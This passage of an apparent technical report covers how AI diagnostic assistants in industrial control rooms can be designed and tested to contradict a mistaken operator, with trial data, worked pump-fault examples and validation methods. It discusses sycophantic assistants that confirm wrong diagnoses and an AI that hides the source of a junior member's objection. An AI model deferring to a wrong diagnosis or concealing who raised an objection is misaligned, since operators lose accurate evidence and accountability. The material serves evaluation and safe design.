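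GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 48% is a poor guide to what a current one would do. But GPT-4 was sometimes influenced by the doctor's input even when instructed to disregard it, so using software to withhold the operator's view from an assistant is safer than instructing the assistant to ignore it.

Keeping the operator's opinion from the assistant takes some care. An operator who suspects a faulty transmitter may raise a work order or mention the suspicion in the shift log, and an assistant that reads either one will learn the opinion. An assistant that works from plant data alone also misses what only the operator knows, such as a strange noise a colleague reported by radio. The main drawback is that an operator who sees the assistant's diagnosis first may never form an independent one.

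### A critique after the operator commits

DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critiquing systems as programs that critique a user's partial or final answer to a problem. It considers them suitable where nobody can give the software complete knowledge or where users are unwilling to hand over the decision, and control rooms meet both conditions.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a trial of a critiquing system, a program that checked medical technologists' reasoning for errors while they worked out which antibodies a patient's blood contained. Across four cases, technologists using the program misdiagnosed significantly less often than a control group with no decision support (p < 0.000005). They also tended to do better than the control group on the one case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover.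 This is encouraging because people often fail to recover when a program that does part of their work for them makes a mistake.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, from the same group, reports a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. They made 29% more errors when the computer completed parts of the analysis on request than when it only criticised their work.

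These results are probably the best for any of the six designs, but they come from expert systems, whose fixed rules did not shift towards a technologist's opinion. A language model that reads the operator's diagnosis in order to criticise it is open to the influence that Everett and colleagues measured. A developer could reduce this risk by having the software list in advance the readings that each possible fault fails to explain, then display the list for whichever fault the operator picks.

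The main drawback of a critique is that it comes after the operator has committed to a diagnosis, when they may already have acted on it.

### Who should judge first

Another page of the nuclear wiki, *Automation Bias*, gives the opposite advice. It recommends that operators prevent automation bias by writing down their own assessment before consulting the assistant.

There is good evidence that what people see first influences them more. In an experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) compared the effect of showing an anchor, a number that can pull an estimate towards it, before or after the relevant information. Estimates moved about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and about 68% when it came afterwards.

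Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

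| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 27% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, cognitive forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the suggestion works better than a short delay. Across all cases, including those where the AI was right, forcing did not improve performance over showing the suggestion immediately.

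Answering first also does not prevent the AI's advice from influencing people afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already recorded an estimate gave it only slightly more weight than the AI's advice when they revised it. The advice seemed to influence them more under time pressure, so the problem may be worse during alarm floods.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so moving towards its answers usually helped them. These averages don't show which order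 is safer in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong.

Much of the dispute disappears if the assistant and the operator each make a diagnosis before seeing the other's, so that neither influences the other. An assistant with access to plant data can make its diagnosis as soon as the alarms arrive, and the software can store it out of the operator's sight. The operator then picks a diagnosis from a short list, without the assistant seeing the choice, and the screen shows both.

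Everett and colleagues intended the doctor and the AI to analyse each case independently, after which the AI would write a comparison. But one always saw the other's answer before giving its own, so neither group in the trial tested fully independent analyses. The AI also left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where the doctor had answered first. Ordinary software could show the two diagnoses side by side more reliably.

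This is the best answer to the dispute, but it has limits. Two separate judgements can still rely on the same broken gauge. Operators in a hurry may skip the entry, so the software should show the assistant's diagnosis anyway after a set time, or immediately if the plant is close to a danger limit. After the comparison, the operator may also supply a new fact that should change the assistant's diagnosis. Kim's test with reminders showed that holding a model to its first answer makes it reject valid corrections. The screen should therefore keep the original diagnosis visible and show any revision next to it, with the fact that prompted it.

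### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary advisers. Bluster always recommends a decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what the user proposes and gives evidence for and against it, but never recommends a decision. At a talk, all but three of more than 100 people told Miller they would prefer Prudence. Miller calls software that works like Prudence evaluative AI and argues that, without a recommendation to accept or reject, people are less likely to fixate on one.

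Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that an observation *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight = log [ p(*e* | *h*) / p(*e* | not *h*) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. An observation that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true scores zero. The missing radiation alarm at Halden would have scored close to zero.

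In experiments, people using this approach made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They were also slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it could have helped them. The size of the benefit in a control room is unknown, because plants seldom have good estimates of these probabilities for rare faults.

The main drawback of evaluative AI is the effort it takes to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) mentions critical infrastructure among the fields it could suit, but only where the decision maker has time to explore the options, and Miller makes the same reservation. That condition fits San Pedro Bay, where the controllers had all night, much better than the last ten minutes at Milford Haven. Preferences expressed at a talk also may not last through a shift, because participants in the meal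 experiment gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

An assistant that follows Prudence too literally would comment only on explanations the operator proposes, so it would again be answering one-sided questions. The display should therefore always include at least one rival explanation that the operator has not mentioned.

### A check that would tell the explanations apart

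An assistant can propose a discriminating check by naming an observation and stating, before anyone looks, what the result should be under each explanation. The operator can agree to look without first being persuaded that the working hypothesis is wrong.

The check can also make a weak warning useful. In the earlier example, operators misdiagnosed only 2% of disturbances, but the chance that the operator was wrong rose to 15.5% when the assistant disagreed. Suppose a second, independent gauge points to the true cause 95% of the time. The chance that the operator is wrong then falls to about 1% if the gauge supports the operator's diagnosis, and rises to about 78% if it contradicts it.

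No trial seems to have measured what happens when an assistant proposes such checks to a crew, but the indirect evidence is promising. One Halden crew reached the right procedure half a minute after making sure that no feedwater was entering the steam generator, and Marozzo and Liò's agent diagnosed less well without its search for contrary observations. OperAItor already proposes checks, but its developers have not scored them.

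Stating in advance what a check should show if the diagnosis is right, and what it should show if the diagnosis is wrong, also shows which checks are useless. For example, the two expected results of checking a suspect transmitter's repair history would be nearly the same.

Checks take time and staff, and some are dangerous. Closing a valve to see what happens may upset the plant, and a field operator should not walk towards a possible gas leak to settle a disagreement. Like the search for oil at "Mile 0", a check can also mislead an operator who does not know how often it would miss the fault.

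### A standing devil's advocate

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's preferred answer. If it objects to every diagnosis, its objection is no evidence that this diagnosis is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, the same as for an assistant that always agrees. Any benefit must come from what people look at or say in response.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave a language model this role in 2024, in groups making decisions with AI help. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) drew on that work in a larger experiment with 138 groups of three strangers. Each group used a text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew.

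In two of the three conditions, a language model followed the chat without knowing the candidates' ratings. After new messages, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate if the group was agreeing too quickly. It intervened only if the best option scored above 70, and the software discarded its message if somebody had written in the meantime. The right candidate was chosen by 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without the model, 26 of 46 (56.5%) when it wrote to the whole group, and also 26 of 46 when it wrote privately to each member.

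That is a large improvement, but the experiment did not test the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and the encouragement. The groups also differed from a crew because their members did not all start out favouring the same wrong answer. A crew looking at the same screens may have little unshared information to pool. The method seems more promising where people know different things, as at Marshall, where the operator in Sarnia had doubts that the control room never properly discussed.

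An advocate may also help a junior person be heard. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of the AI, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another preferred to save the energy and decide without AI if the outcome was going to be the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a version in which the junior member can privately send an argument to the AI, which presents it as its own.

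This might have helped the Halden operators whose supervisor did not accept that the gauges were stuck. But hiding the source of an objection is a bad idea in a control room, because the supervisor needs to know whether it comes from someone who has looked at the pump or from a program designed to object.

### Calling in a second person

Airlines had to deal with crew members' objections being ignored long before AI. Their training in communication and teamwork, called crew resource management, teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. One of its techniques is graded assertiveness, in which a speaker who gets no adequate response becomes more direct in agreed steps. A common version, called PACE, has four steps: probe with a question, alert the other person to the danger, challenge the plan, and declare an emergency by taking or demanding immediate action.

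An assistant could follow the first three steps, then call a supervisor or an engineer instead of taking the last. Nobody appears to have tested this in a control room, but Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a related arrangement in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides between the two answers.

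Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos, to simulate bringing in a second person, who judges separately, when the first disagrees with the AI. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases, whereas people given its advice adopted it in only 34%. However, the second person rejected only 47% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 80% for people given its advice. People who judge separately tend to find the same cases difficult.

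We can apply these rates to the earlier two-cause example, in which the assistant correctly agrees with the operator 720 times and disagrees 260 times, 180 of them correctly.

| Who settles the 260 disagreements | Settled correctly | Right in total |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, after seeing the advice | 125 | 845 |
| A second person, at the observed rates | 165 | 885 |
| Nobody, because the assistant's answer always stands | 180 | 900 |
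| A second person, right 80% of the time and fully independent | 208 | 928 |

The calculation is rough, because the rates come from other tasks and mostly from less accurate AI, but it shows how much the result depends on the second person's independence. A supervisor who has listened to the operator for ten minutes, or who relies on the same faulty gauge, is closer to the second row than the last. It would be better to show the supervisor the readings and ask for a diagnosis before revealing the other two diagnoses.

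Escalation requires more people. In the ten datasets, between about a fifth and a half of cases needed a second person. A night shift may not have one free, and if the supervisor made the original diagnosis, the call has to go to someone outside the room. Operators may also resent an assistant that appeals to someone above them. A plant could reserve escalation for disagreements that are both unresolved and dangerous.

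### Advice that matches the operator's own style

A study of air traffic controllers offers some evidence of how professionals receive advice that differs from what they would have done. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013), by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 16 professional controllers received suggestions for keeping aircraft apart. Some suggestions matched the controller's own way of solving the problem, which the researchers call strategic conformance. These were disguised replays of the controller's earlier solutions. Controllers accepted the matching suggestions more often, agreed with them more and answered them faster than the others.

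Even so, controllers rejected 25% of the matching suggestions, which were their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) investigated why in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. In questionnaires, controllers viewed a human source more favourably than automation. But only ten of the 14 participants had solved the same conflict in the same way all four times, so some rejections may reflect people changing their minds.

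Later results are mixed. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) found no significant effect in nine trainees. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared advice based on each controller's habits, advice based on the group's habits, and software-optimised advice that ignored both. In this study of 34 controllers, conformance again affected acceptance and agreement.

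In most of these experiments, matching the controller's style did no harm, because either solution would keep the aircraft apart. But with a diagnosis, the suggestion an operator would most readily accept may be wrong. A plant that chose its assistant by how often operators accepted its advice could end up with the most sycophantic one.

Westin and colleagues define style to include the reasoning as well as the solution, so designers could have an assistant follow the operator's usual reasoning even when it disagrees with the diagnosis. If an operator normally starts from pressure trends, the assistant can point to the part of the pressure trend that does not fit the diagnosis. The conclusion would still be unwelcome, but the operator could evaluate it without having to learn a new way of thinking during a disturbance. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes disagreement more acceptable.

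### The case for an assistant that keeps quiet

There are good reasons not to want an assistant to disagree at all. In an emergency, the operator's attention may be the scarcest resource. An objection takes time to read and longer to evaluate, while other alarms go unanswered. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Nuclear crews also have symptom-based procedures that let them act without settling the diagnosis, and arguing about the diagnosis could distract them from following those procedures.

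Operators will learn to ignore an assistant that is usually wrong when it objects. The nuclear wiki describes a related danger, in which so much of the output is generic that people stop evaluating it and miss the one alert that matters. Unrequested advice that contradicts someone's first idea can also provoke resistance, according to research that Buçinca and colleagues cite.

The operator is trained and authorised to run the plant and, unlike the assistant, will have to answer for what happens. If the software logs every objection, an overruled warning will look damning after an accident, even if the previous forty were false. Knowing this, some operators will give way to the assistant to protect themselves, even when they are right. Decisions would then rest with a system that nobody can hold to account, while the operator would still take the blame for the results.

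A calculation can support this view too. In the example where operators are wrong in 2% of cases, the assistant dissents rightly 18 times and wrongly 98 times in 1,000 disturbances. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people gave up a wrong answer after correct advice 34% of the time, and a right answer after wrong advice 20% of the time. At those rates, the assistant would correct about six errors and cause about 20, so a plant would be better off without it.

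That result depends on operators deciding on the spot whom to believe. If they instead responded to each dissent by checking the independent gauge, which is right 95% of the time, and followed its reading, they would correct about 17 of the 18 errors and make about five new ones. The argument from false dissent is therefore strong against an assistant that announces a rival diagnosis, but much weaker against one that proposes a quick check.

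The argument that disagreeing would distract the operator is strongest in the first minutes of an emergency and when the operator would do the same thing next under either diagnosis. An assistant should usually keep quiet in those situations. At Marshall and San Pedro Bay, the crews had hours, and their next action was to restart the pumps, which would make the damage much worse if their diagnosis was wrong.

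An operator who is responsible for a decision has a strong claim to see the evidence against it. A plant can also reduce defensive decisions by treating a reasoned rejection of the assistant's advice as normal work. These objections are reasons for an assistant to say nothing about the diagnosis, but they don't support telling the operator that a mistaken diagnosis is right, as a sycophantic assistant does.

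### One pump fault on the screen

Suppose that pump P-2 sends cooling water to storage tank T-4. Between 13:30 and 14:10, the pump's flow reading falls from 120 to 80 cubic metres an hour. At 14:10 the operator enters the diagnosis that the flow meter is reading low, as it has twice this year. In fact, the strainer that keeps debris out of the pump is clogging. The motor current has also dropped, from 62 to 55 amps, which a faulty flow meter would not explain. If the flow keeps falling at this rate, it will reach the pump's safe minimum of 50 cubic metres an hour at 14:40.

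The tank has a sight glass, a transparent tube that shows the water level and is not connected to the control system. Users draw a steady 60 cubic metres an hour from the tank, which has a surface area of 100 square metres. In six minutes, the level should rise 6 cm if the pump is still delivering 120 cubic metres an hour, but only about 2 cm if it is delivering about 80.

| Design | Words on the screen | When to stop |
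|---|---|---|
| Separate diagnosis | "Assistant, 14:09, before your entry: P-2 strainer partly blocked. You, 14:10: flow meter reading low." | Show once. Show again only if either diagnosis changes. |
| Critique | "A low-reading flow meter does not explain the drop in motor current from 62 to 55 A." | Show once, then shrink to a mark beside the diagnosis. Return if another reading fails to fit. |
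| Evidence for and against | "Meter low. For: two earlier faults. Against: motor current down. Strainer blocked. For: motor current down, cleaning overdue. Against: vibration normal." | Never interrupt. Update the panel quietly. |
| Discriminating check | "Read the T-4 sight glass now and in 6 minutes. Up 6 cm: meter is reading low. Up 2 cm: pump is delivering less." | Stop when someone enters the result or declines with a reason. One reminder after 8 minutes. |
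| Devil's advocate | "Routine challenge, not a warning: if the flow really were 80, what else would you expect to see?" | Once per diagnosis, and never during an alarm flood. |
| Second person | To the supervisor, 14:25: "P-2 flow is 65 and falling. It may reach the safe minimum in 15 minutes. Operator and assistant disagree on the cause. What is your diagnosis? Theirs will appear after you answer." | Stop when the supervisor takes charge of the decision. Call the on-call engineer if there is no reply in 3 minutes. |

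For this fault, the discriminating check is the best message to show first. It takes one field operator six minutes, leaves most of the half-hour margin, and uses a measurement independent of the suspect meter. The separate diagnosis could appear above it in one line, so the operator knows why the assistant is asking. The routine challenge adds the least, because the assistant already has a specific reason for doubt.

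The assistant should speak again when a reading, a deadline or the operator's diagnosis has changed enough to affect what someone should do, and otherwise keep quiet. The duplicate checker in the dissenting-minority system described above instead measures how similar a new message is to earlier ones. Designers need a better rule for a control room, where "P-2 flow is 80 and falling" and "P-2 flow is 65 and falling" are almost identical sentences, but the second means that half the available time has gone.

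It should also concede clearly. If the tank rises by 6 cm, the screen should read: "T-4 is up 6 cm. This supports your diagnosis that the flow meter is reading low. Strainer warning withdrawn." The drop in motor current would still need explaining, but no longer urgently. If the tank rises by 2 cm, the message should be just as short: "T-4 is up 2 cm. The pump is delivering less water. Check the strainer before 14:40."

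A rise of 4 cm would fit neither prediction. It would mean a flow of about 100, so the strainer could be partly blocked while the meter also reads low. An assistant that could only choose between the two original diagnoses would get this wrong.

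## How to validate that an assistant disagrees when it should

A plant has to test directly whether an assistant will contradict a mistaken operator, because neither overall accuracy nor users' ratings show this. It needs more than one kind of test. Automated tests can run the assistant through thousands of simulated events in a day, but no crew reads the answers. Simulator sessions show how crews react to the answers, but a plant can afford only a few dozen runs. Live operation supplies real faults, though operators misdiagnose few of them. It makes sense to start with the automated tests, which are the cheapest, to screen out any assistant that gives in to a mistaken opinion typed into the prompt before a crew uses it.

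### Paired tests without a crew

The tester needs events with known causes, such as simulator scenarios or past disturbances that maintenance staff later explained. The assistant receives each event's readings and alarms in four separate sessions. Two sessions include no opinion from the operator, and comparing them shows how much the answers vary by chance. In the third session the operator states the correct diagnosis, and in the fourth a wrong one. The event is equally hard in all four sessions, so any difference in the answers comes from the operator's message or from chance.

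The wrong diagnosis used in a test should be one that a competent operator might believe. The best source is mistakes that crews have made in simulators or in incidents. If the tester picks wrong causes at random, an assistant can pass by rejecting only diagnoses that are obviously implausible.

The tester should also vary who is speaking and how. The speaker can be a trainee or the shift supervisor, can ask "could it be the transmitter?" or state that it is, and can say so once or repeat it three times without new evidence. That makes eight versions of each hypothesis, or 18 runs per event including the two without an opinion. For 200 events the total is 3,600 runs, which is still practical. Averaging over the versions can hide a high flip rate in one of them. If the rate is 3% in seven versions and 20% when a confident supervisor insists, the average is only about 5%. One of the eight versions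 may also look bad by chance, so the tester should repeat the worst one on new events.

In some runs, the operator should report a relevant new fact, to catch an assistant that rejects valid corrections. Some events should also include a failed instrument, to catch errors that the operator and the assistant share.

Four measures summarise the results:

- The net flip rate covers only events that the assistant diagnoses correctly without an opinion. It is the share the assistant gets wrong after hearing a wrong hypothesis, minus the share it gets wrong when the tester simply asks again.
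- The false confirmation rate is the share of all runs with a wrong hypothesis in which the assistant supports it.
- The justified dissent rate is the share of those same runs in which the assistant tells the operator that the hypothesis may be wrong.
- The false dissent rate is the share of runs with a correct hypothesis in which the assistant dissents.

In symbols, the first measure is

net flip rate = P(wrong after a wrong hypothesis | right at first) − P(wrong when asked again | right at first),

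which is the formula Kim used for advice from an outside source. The table applies all four measures to invented results for two assistants, using 200 events and one version of each message. In the runs it leaves out, the assistant neither supported the hypothesis nor dissented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no opinion stated | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Of those 160, wrong when asked again | 8 | 8 |
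| Of those 160, wrong after a wrong hypothesis | 56 | 16 |
| Net flip rate | 30% | 5% |
| Supports a wrong hypothesis (false confirmation) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Dissents from a wrong hypothesis (justified dissent) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| Supports a correct hypothesis | 184 of 200 (92%) | 154 of 200 (77%) |
| Dissents from a correct hypothesis (false dissent) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

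The two assistants are equally accurate on their own, so an ordinary accuracy test would rate them the same. But B's agreement is much stronger evidence that the operator is right. B is 7.7 times as likely to agree when the operator is right as when the operator is wrong (77% divided by 10%), compared with 2.6 times for A.

The flip rate alone would miss part of assistant A's problem. Assistant A misdiagnosed 40 events before anyone stated an opinion, and some of its 70 false confirmations could come from those errors. Training it to resist users would not remove those confirmations.

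Whether B is the better choice depends on how often operators are wrong and what a false dissent leads to. Half the hypotheses in this test were wrong, far more than in a real control room. If operators misdiagnose 2% of 1,000 disturbances, A confirms seven of the 20 mistakes and B confirms two, but B wrongly dissents 196 times and A only 49. B therefore prevents five false confirmations but adds 147 false dissents. Checking those at two minutes each takes about five hours, which seems worthwhile on a pipeline, but not if each false dissent leads to a shutdown. If operators are wrong 20% of the time, B prevents 50 false confirmations and adds 120 false dissents. A plant should work out these numbers with its own error rate and set its pass marks before it sees any results.

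Someone also has to judge whether each answer agrees with the operator's diagnosis. Engineers reading at leisure will notice warnings that a busy person would miss, so it is better to show each answer for ten seconds to operators who are occupied with another task, then ask them whether the assistant agreed. The tester should also keep the test events secret so that developers can't tune the assistant to pass.

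This stage can prove with precision that an assistant's answers depend too much on what the operator believes, but not that a good warning will change what a crew does.

### Simulator trials with crews

To test whether an assistant helps crews correct a mistaken diagnosis, researchers need crews that have made one. They can build strong early signs of a wrong cause into the scenario or have the outgoing shift hand over the wrong explanation, as happened at Marshall. The handover is more dependable because every crew starts from the same mistake.

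The scenario should be hard enough that many crews would fail without help. If every crew recovers in time without the assistant, the assistant cannot improve the result, so a scenario that defeats about half of those crews is more informative. The Halden trials, whose design is set out in *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods*, had a different purpose. Dang, Bye and colleagues wanted to learn about error rates in real plants, so they had little interest in scenarios that would defeat 20% to 50% of crews, which often need a far-fetched combination of faults.

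Each of these scenarios needs a matching scenario that starts with the same signs but in which the obvious cause is the right one. Otherwise, an assistant that objected to everything would look excellent. In some runs of the matching scenarios, the researchers can replay a mistaken objection the assistant made in the offline tests and see how it affects a crew whose diagnosis was right.

Half the crews should have the assistant in one pair of scenarios and the other half in a second pair, so that every crew also works without it. The main outcomes are how long the crew takes to name the right cause, how long it takes to make the plant safe, and whether the plant passes a danger limit before then. When the assistant wrongly disagrees, researchers should count the crews that abandon a correct diagnosis, the minutes lost and the unnecessary shutdowns.

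When there are few crews, measuring how long each takes to correct the mistake is more useful than recording a pass or fail. Suppose all seven crews with the assistant correct the mistake in time. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if no more than two of seven crews without the assistant did the same. A pass-or-fail comparison would therefore miss a smaller but still valuable benefit.

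Researchers should work out what a crew believes from recordings of its conversation. Stopping the run to ask for a diagnosis might prompt the crew to reconsider, and the trial would then measure the effect of the question.

### Integrated system validation under NUREG-0711

Nuclear plants already have a method for trials like this, called integrated system validation, which tests the crew, displays, procedures and plant simulator together against set performance criteria. NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, describes what NRC reviewers look for. It draws on the methodology in *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997).

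A plant that changes its control room should expect the NRC to review such a validation if the change may alter operators' tasks, make those tasks more demanding, or affect displays and procedures in ways that could worsen performance. Minor changes may not need a validation. A tool that offers diagnoses during an emergency could plausibly have all three effects, even if it is an optional chat window that the supplier describes as minor.

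Several of the NRC's criteria bear directly on an assistant:

- Nobody on the validation team may have worked on the design.
- The participants should be people like those who will use the system, so licensed operators, not instructors or engineers.
- Information must reach the crew with the same delays as in the plant. If the assistant takes 40 seconds to answer there, it must take 40 seconds in the test.
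- People who play staff outside the control room need scripted answers to likely questions. For an assistant that proposes checks, the script has to include what a field operator would find.
- Crews practise until their performance levels off, but never on the test scenarios, and any crew that takes part in the pilot study takes no part in the real one.
- The plant must say in advance which measures decide whether the design passes, and must resolve any failure on those measures before the NRC accepts the design.

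The pass mark can come from an engineering limit, such as the minutes available before a tank overflows, or from a benchmark, meaning the performance of an existing system already considered acceptable. The natural benchmark for an assistant is the same control room without the assistant. The NRC prefers to balance scenarios across crews rather than assign them at random, because random assignment removes bias only when there are many crews.

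Even when the assistant confirms a mistaken diagnosis, the crew can pass such a validation if a procedure or an alert colleague catches the mistake. The plant should therefore report the crew's performance separately from how often the assistant disagreed, because otherwise the validation could approve an assistant whose errors the rest of the control room had to correct.

The NRC also expects plants to record what the test left out, and it gives conflict between safety and production as an example. A crew that readily stops simulated pumps after the assistant's warning may hesitate to stop real ones when customers are waiting for the oil.

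### What a clean record is worth

Suppose 14 crews each face one scenario with a tempting wrong cause, and the assistant dissents clearly every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 14 trials, *p* is 19.3%. An assistant that stayed silent or agreed in almost one case out of five would still pass all 14 trials one time in 20. The next table gives the bound for other numbers of trials, with no failures and with one.

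| Independent trials | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% | 29.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Few plants could run 300 crew trials, let alone 2,995. Dang and colleagues accepted a similar limit at Halden, where they expected crews to fail too rarely for the runs to yield an error rate. Validation therefore has to rely on offline tests for the large number of trials and on simulator runs to show that the assistant's warnings work on people.

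A large number of trials provides strong evidence only if the trials are independent. If a tester runs one scenario 300 times, the assistant sees the same readings each time, and if it handles them correctly once, it will probably do so nearly every time. The tester learns that the assistant's answer to that event is stable, but learns almost nothing about how it would respond to an event involving a different valve or sensor.

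Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% if runs of the same scenario always give the same result, because there are then only 30 independent trials, and 1.0% if all 300 runs are independent. Without any failures, the tester can't tell where between these two figures the correct bound lies, so 9.5% is the figure to report. Kim dealt with the same problem by treating each simulated plant run as one unit when calculating margins of error, no matter how many models had diagnosed it.

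Even separate scenarios may vary less than their number suggests, for example if one engineer wrote them all around the same type of transmitter. The bound also holds only for events like those in the test and for the version of the assistant tested. If the supplier changes the model, earlier results no longer count towards the bound.

Testing with crews is also difficult because they know that something is about to go wrong. The NRC warns that participants may want a particular result, try to supply what the testers seem to want, guess how performance ought to differ between conditions, or try harder because someone is watching. Any of these could make a crew question the assistant more than it would on an ordinary night shift, in which case the trial would underestimate the harm from false confirmation. Small cues from the staff running the session can also alert the crew.

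After one scenario in which the obvious cause was wrong, a crew will probably distrust the obvious cause in the next. A crew's first such scenario therefore gives its most trustworthy result, and 14 crews can provide only 14 of those. Researchers can reduce the suspicion by placing the scenario in routine refresher training, among several faults whose obvious cause is correct, and by explaining the purpose afterwards. The crews should agree in advance to take part in tests of this kind. Some suspicion will remain, which is one reason to keep testing after the simulator stage.

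### Silent running beside a live control room

In silent running, the assistant makes diagnoses from live data, but the software hides them from the operators. Engineers later compare the diagnoses with the causes maintenance staff found. Silent running exposes the assistant to the drifting sensors, missing readings and half-finished repairs that a simulator tends to leave out. Engineers can also count the warnings each shift would have received.

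Operators don't type their opinions to a hidden assistant, so the plant needs another way to record their working hypotheses. Operators could pick a cause from a short list during each disturbance, or engineers could find the cause they suspected in the shift log. The assistant can then diagnose each disturbance once with the operator's view and once without it, which repeats the paired test on real events.

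A year of this measures false dissent well but justified dissent poorly. Suppose a plant has 500 disturbances a year and its operators misdiagnose 2% of them. The assistant meets 490 correct diagnoses, and if it would have dissented from 49 of them, its false dissent rate is 10%, give or take about three percentage points. It meets only ten wrong diagnoses. Even if it would have dissented from all ten, it could miss up to 26% of such mistakes. Several plants with the same assistant could pool their cases, provided their equipment is similar enough.

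Engineers will naturally look into the disagreements. They also need to investigate a random sample of the disturbances in which the operator and the assistant agreed, because false confirmations occur only when the two agree.

The plant must decide beforehand what to do if the hidden assistant detects a leak that the crew has dismissed. Withholding the warning to protect the trial would be indefensible. An engineer outside the control room could read the most serious warnings as they arrive and phone the shift. That event would no longer count as silent running, but the loss to the trial would be small.

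### Monitoring after the assistant goes live

Operators may check less as they get used to an assistant that is usually right, and a test at the start cannot measure this. Stein, writing about AI in regulators' safety reviews, points out that how well people oversee a system when it is introduced may not predict how well they oversee it two years later. He recommends tracking how often people accept or change the AI's recommendations, how well they document disagreements, how thoroughly they check, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch in blind tests. If operators change fewer recommendations or catch fewer inserted errors over time, that may be an early sign of overreliance.

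Most of this applies to a control room, but a plant should insert wrong diagnoses only in the simulator, never during live operation. It can also have crews practise without the assistant so that they keep the skill to judge its diagnoses.

If the assistant disagreed with 12% of diagnoses last year and 6% this year, the operators may have improved, or an update may have made the assistant more deferential. Running the same secret set of paired tests every month and after every update would help tell the two apart, because operators don't take part in the tests.

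The plant's logs must also cover everything the operator had said before each answer, not only the question that prompted it. An operator might blame the transmitter at 2:10 and ask at 2:30 only whether the pressure trend looks normal. An investigator who saw just the second message would take the assistant's reassuring reply for an independent opinion. For each answer, the log should hold:

- the readings and alarms the assistant had received by then
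- every statement of the operator's view it had read, including notes in the shift log and work orders
- any diagnosis it had made before reading them
- the version of the model and its instructions
- the exact words on the screen and when they appeared
- what the operator did next, and the cause that staff eventually found

Engineers should use the log to rerun questions without the operator's opinion, both after accidents and for a sample of ordinary shifts. If managers use the same records to discipline operators for wrong guesses, operators will stop typing what they think, and the plant will lose information it needs.

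### What the EU AI Act requires

None of the main laws and guidance documents on control rooms or AI expressly requires testing an assistant with a mistaken operator, although some come close to doing so.

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, though not every AI system in these sectors counts (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the dates that apply since the July amendments. The duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027. An assistant that reaches the market before then is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already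 covered by EU product safety law.

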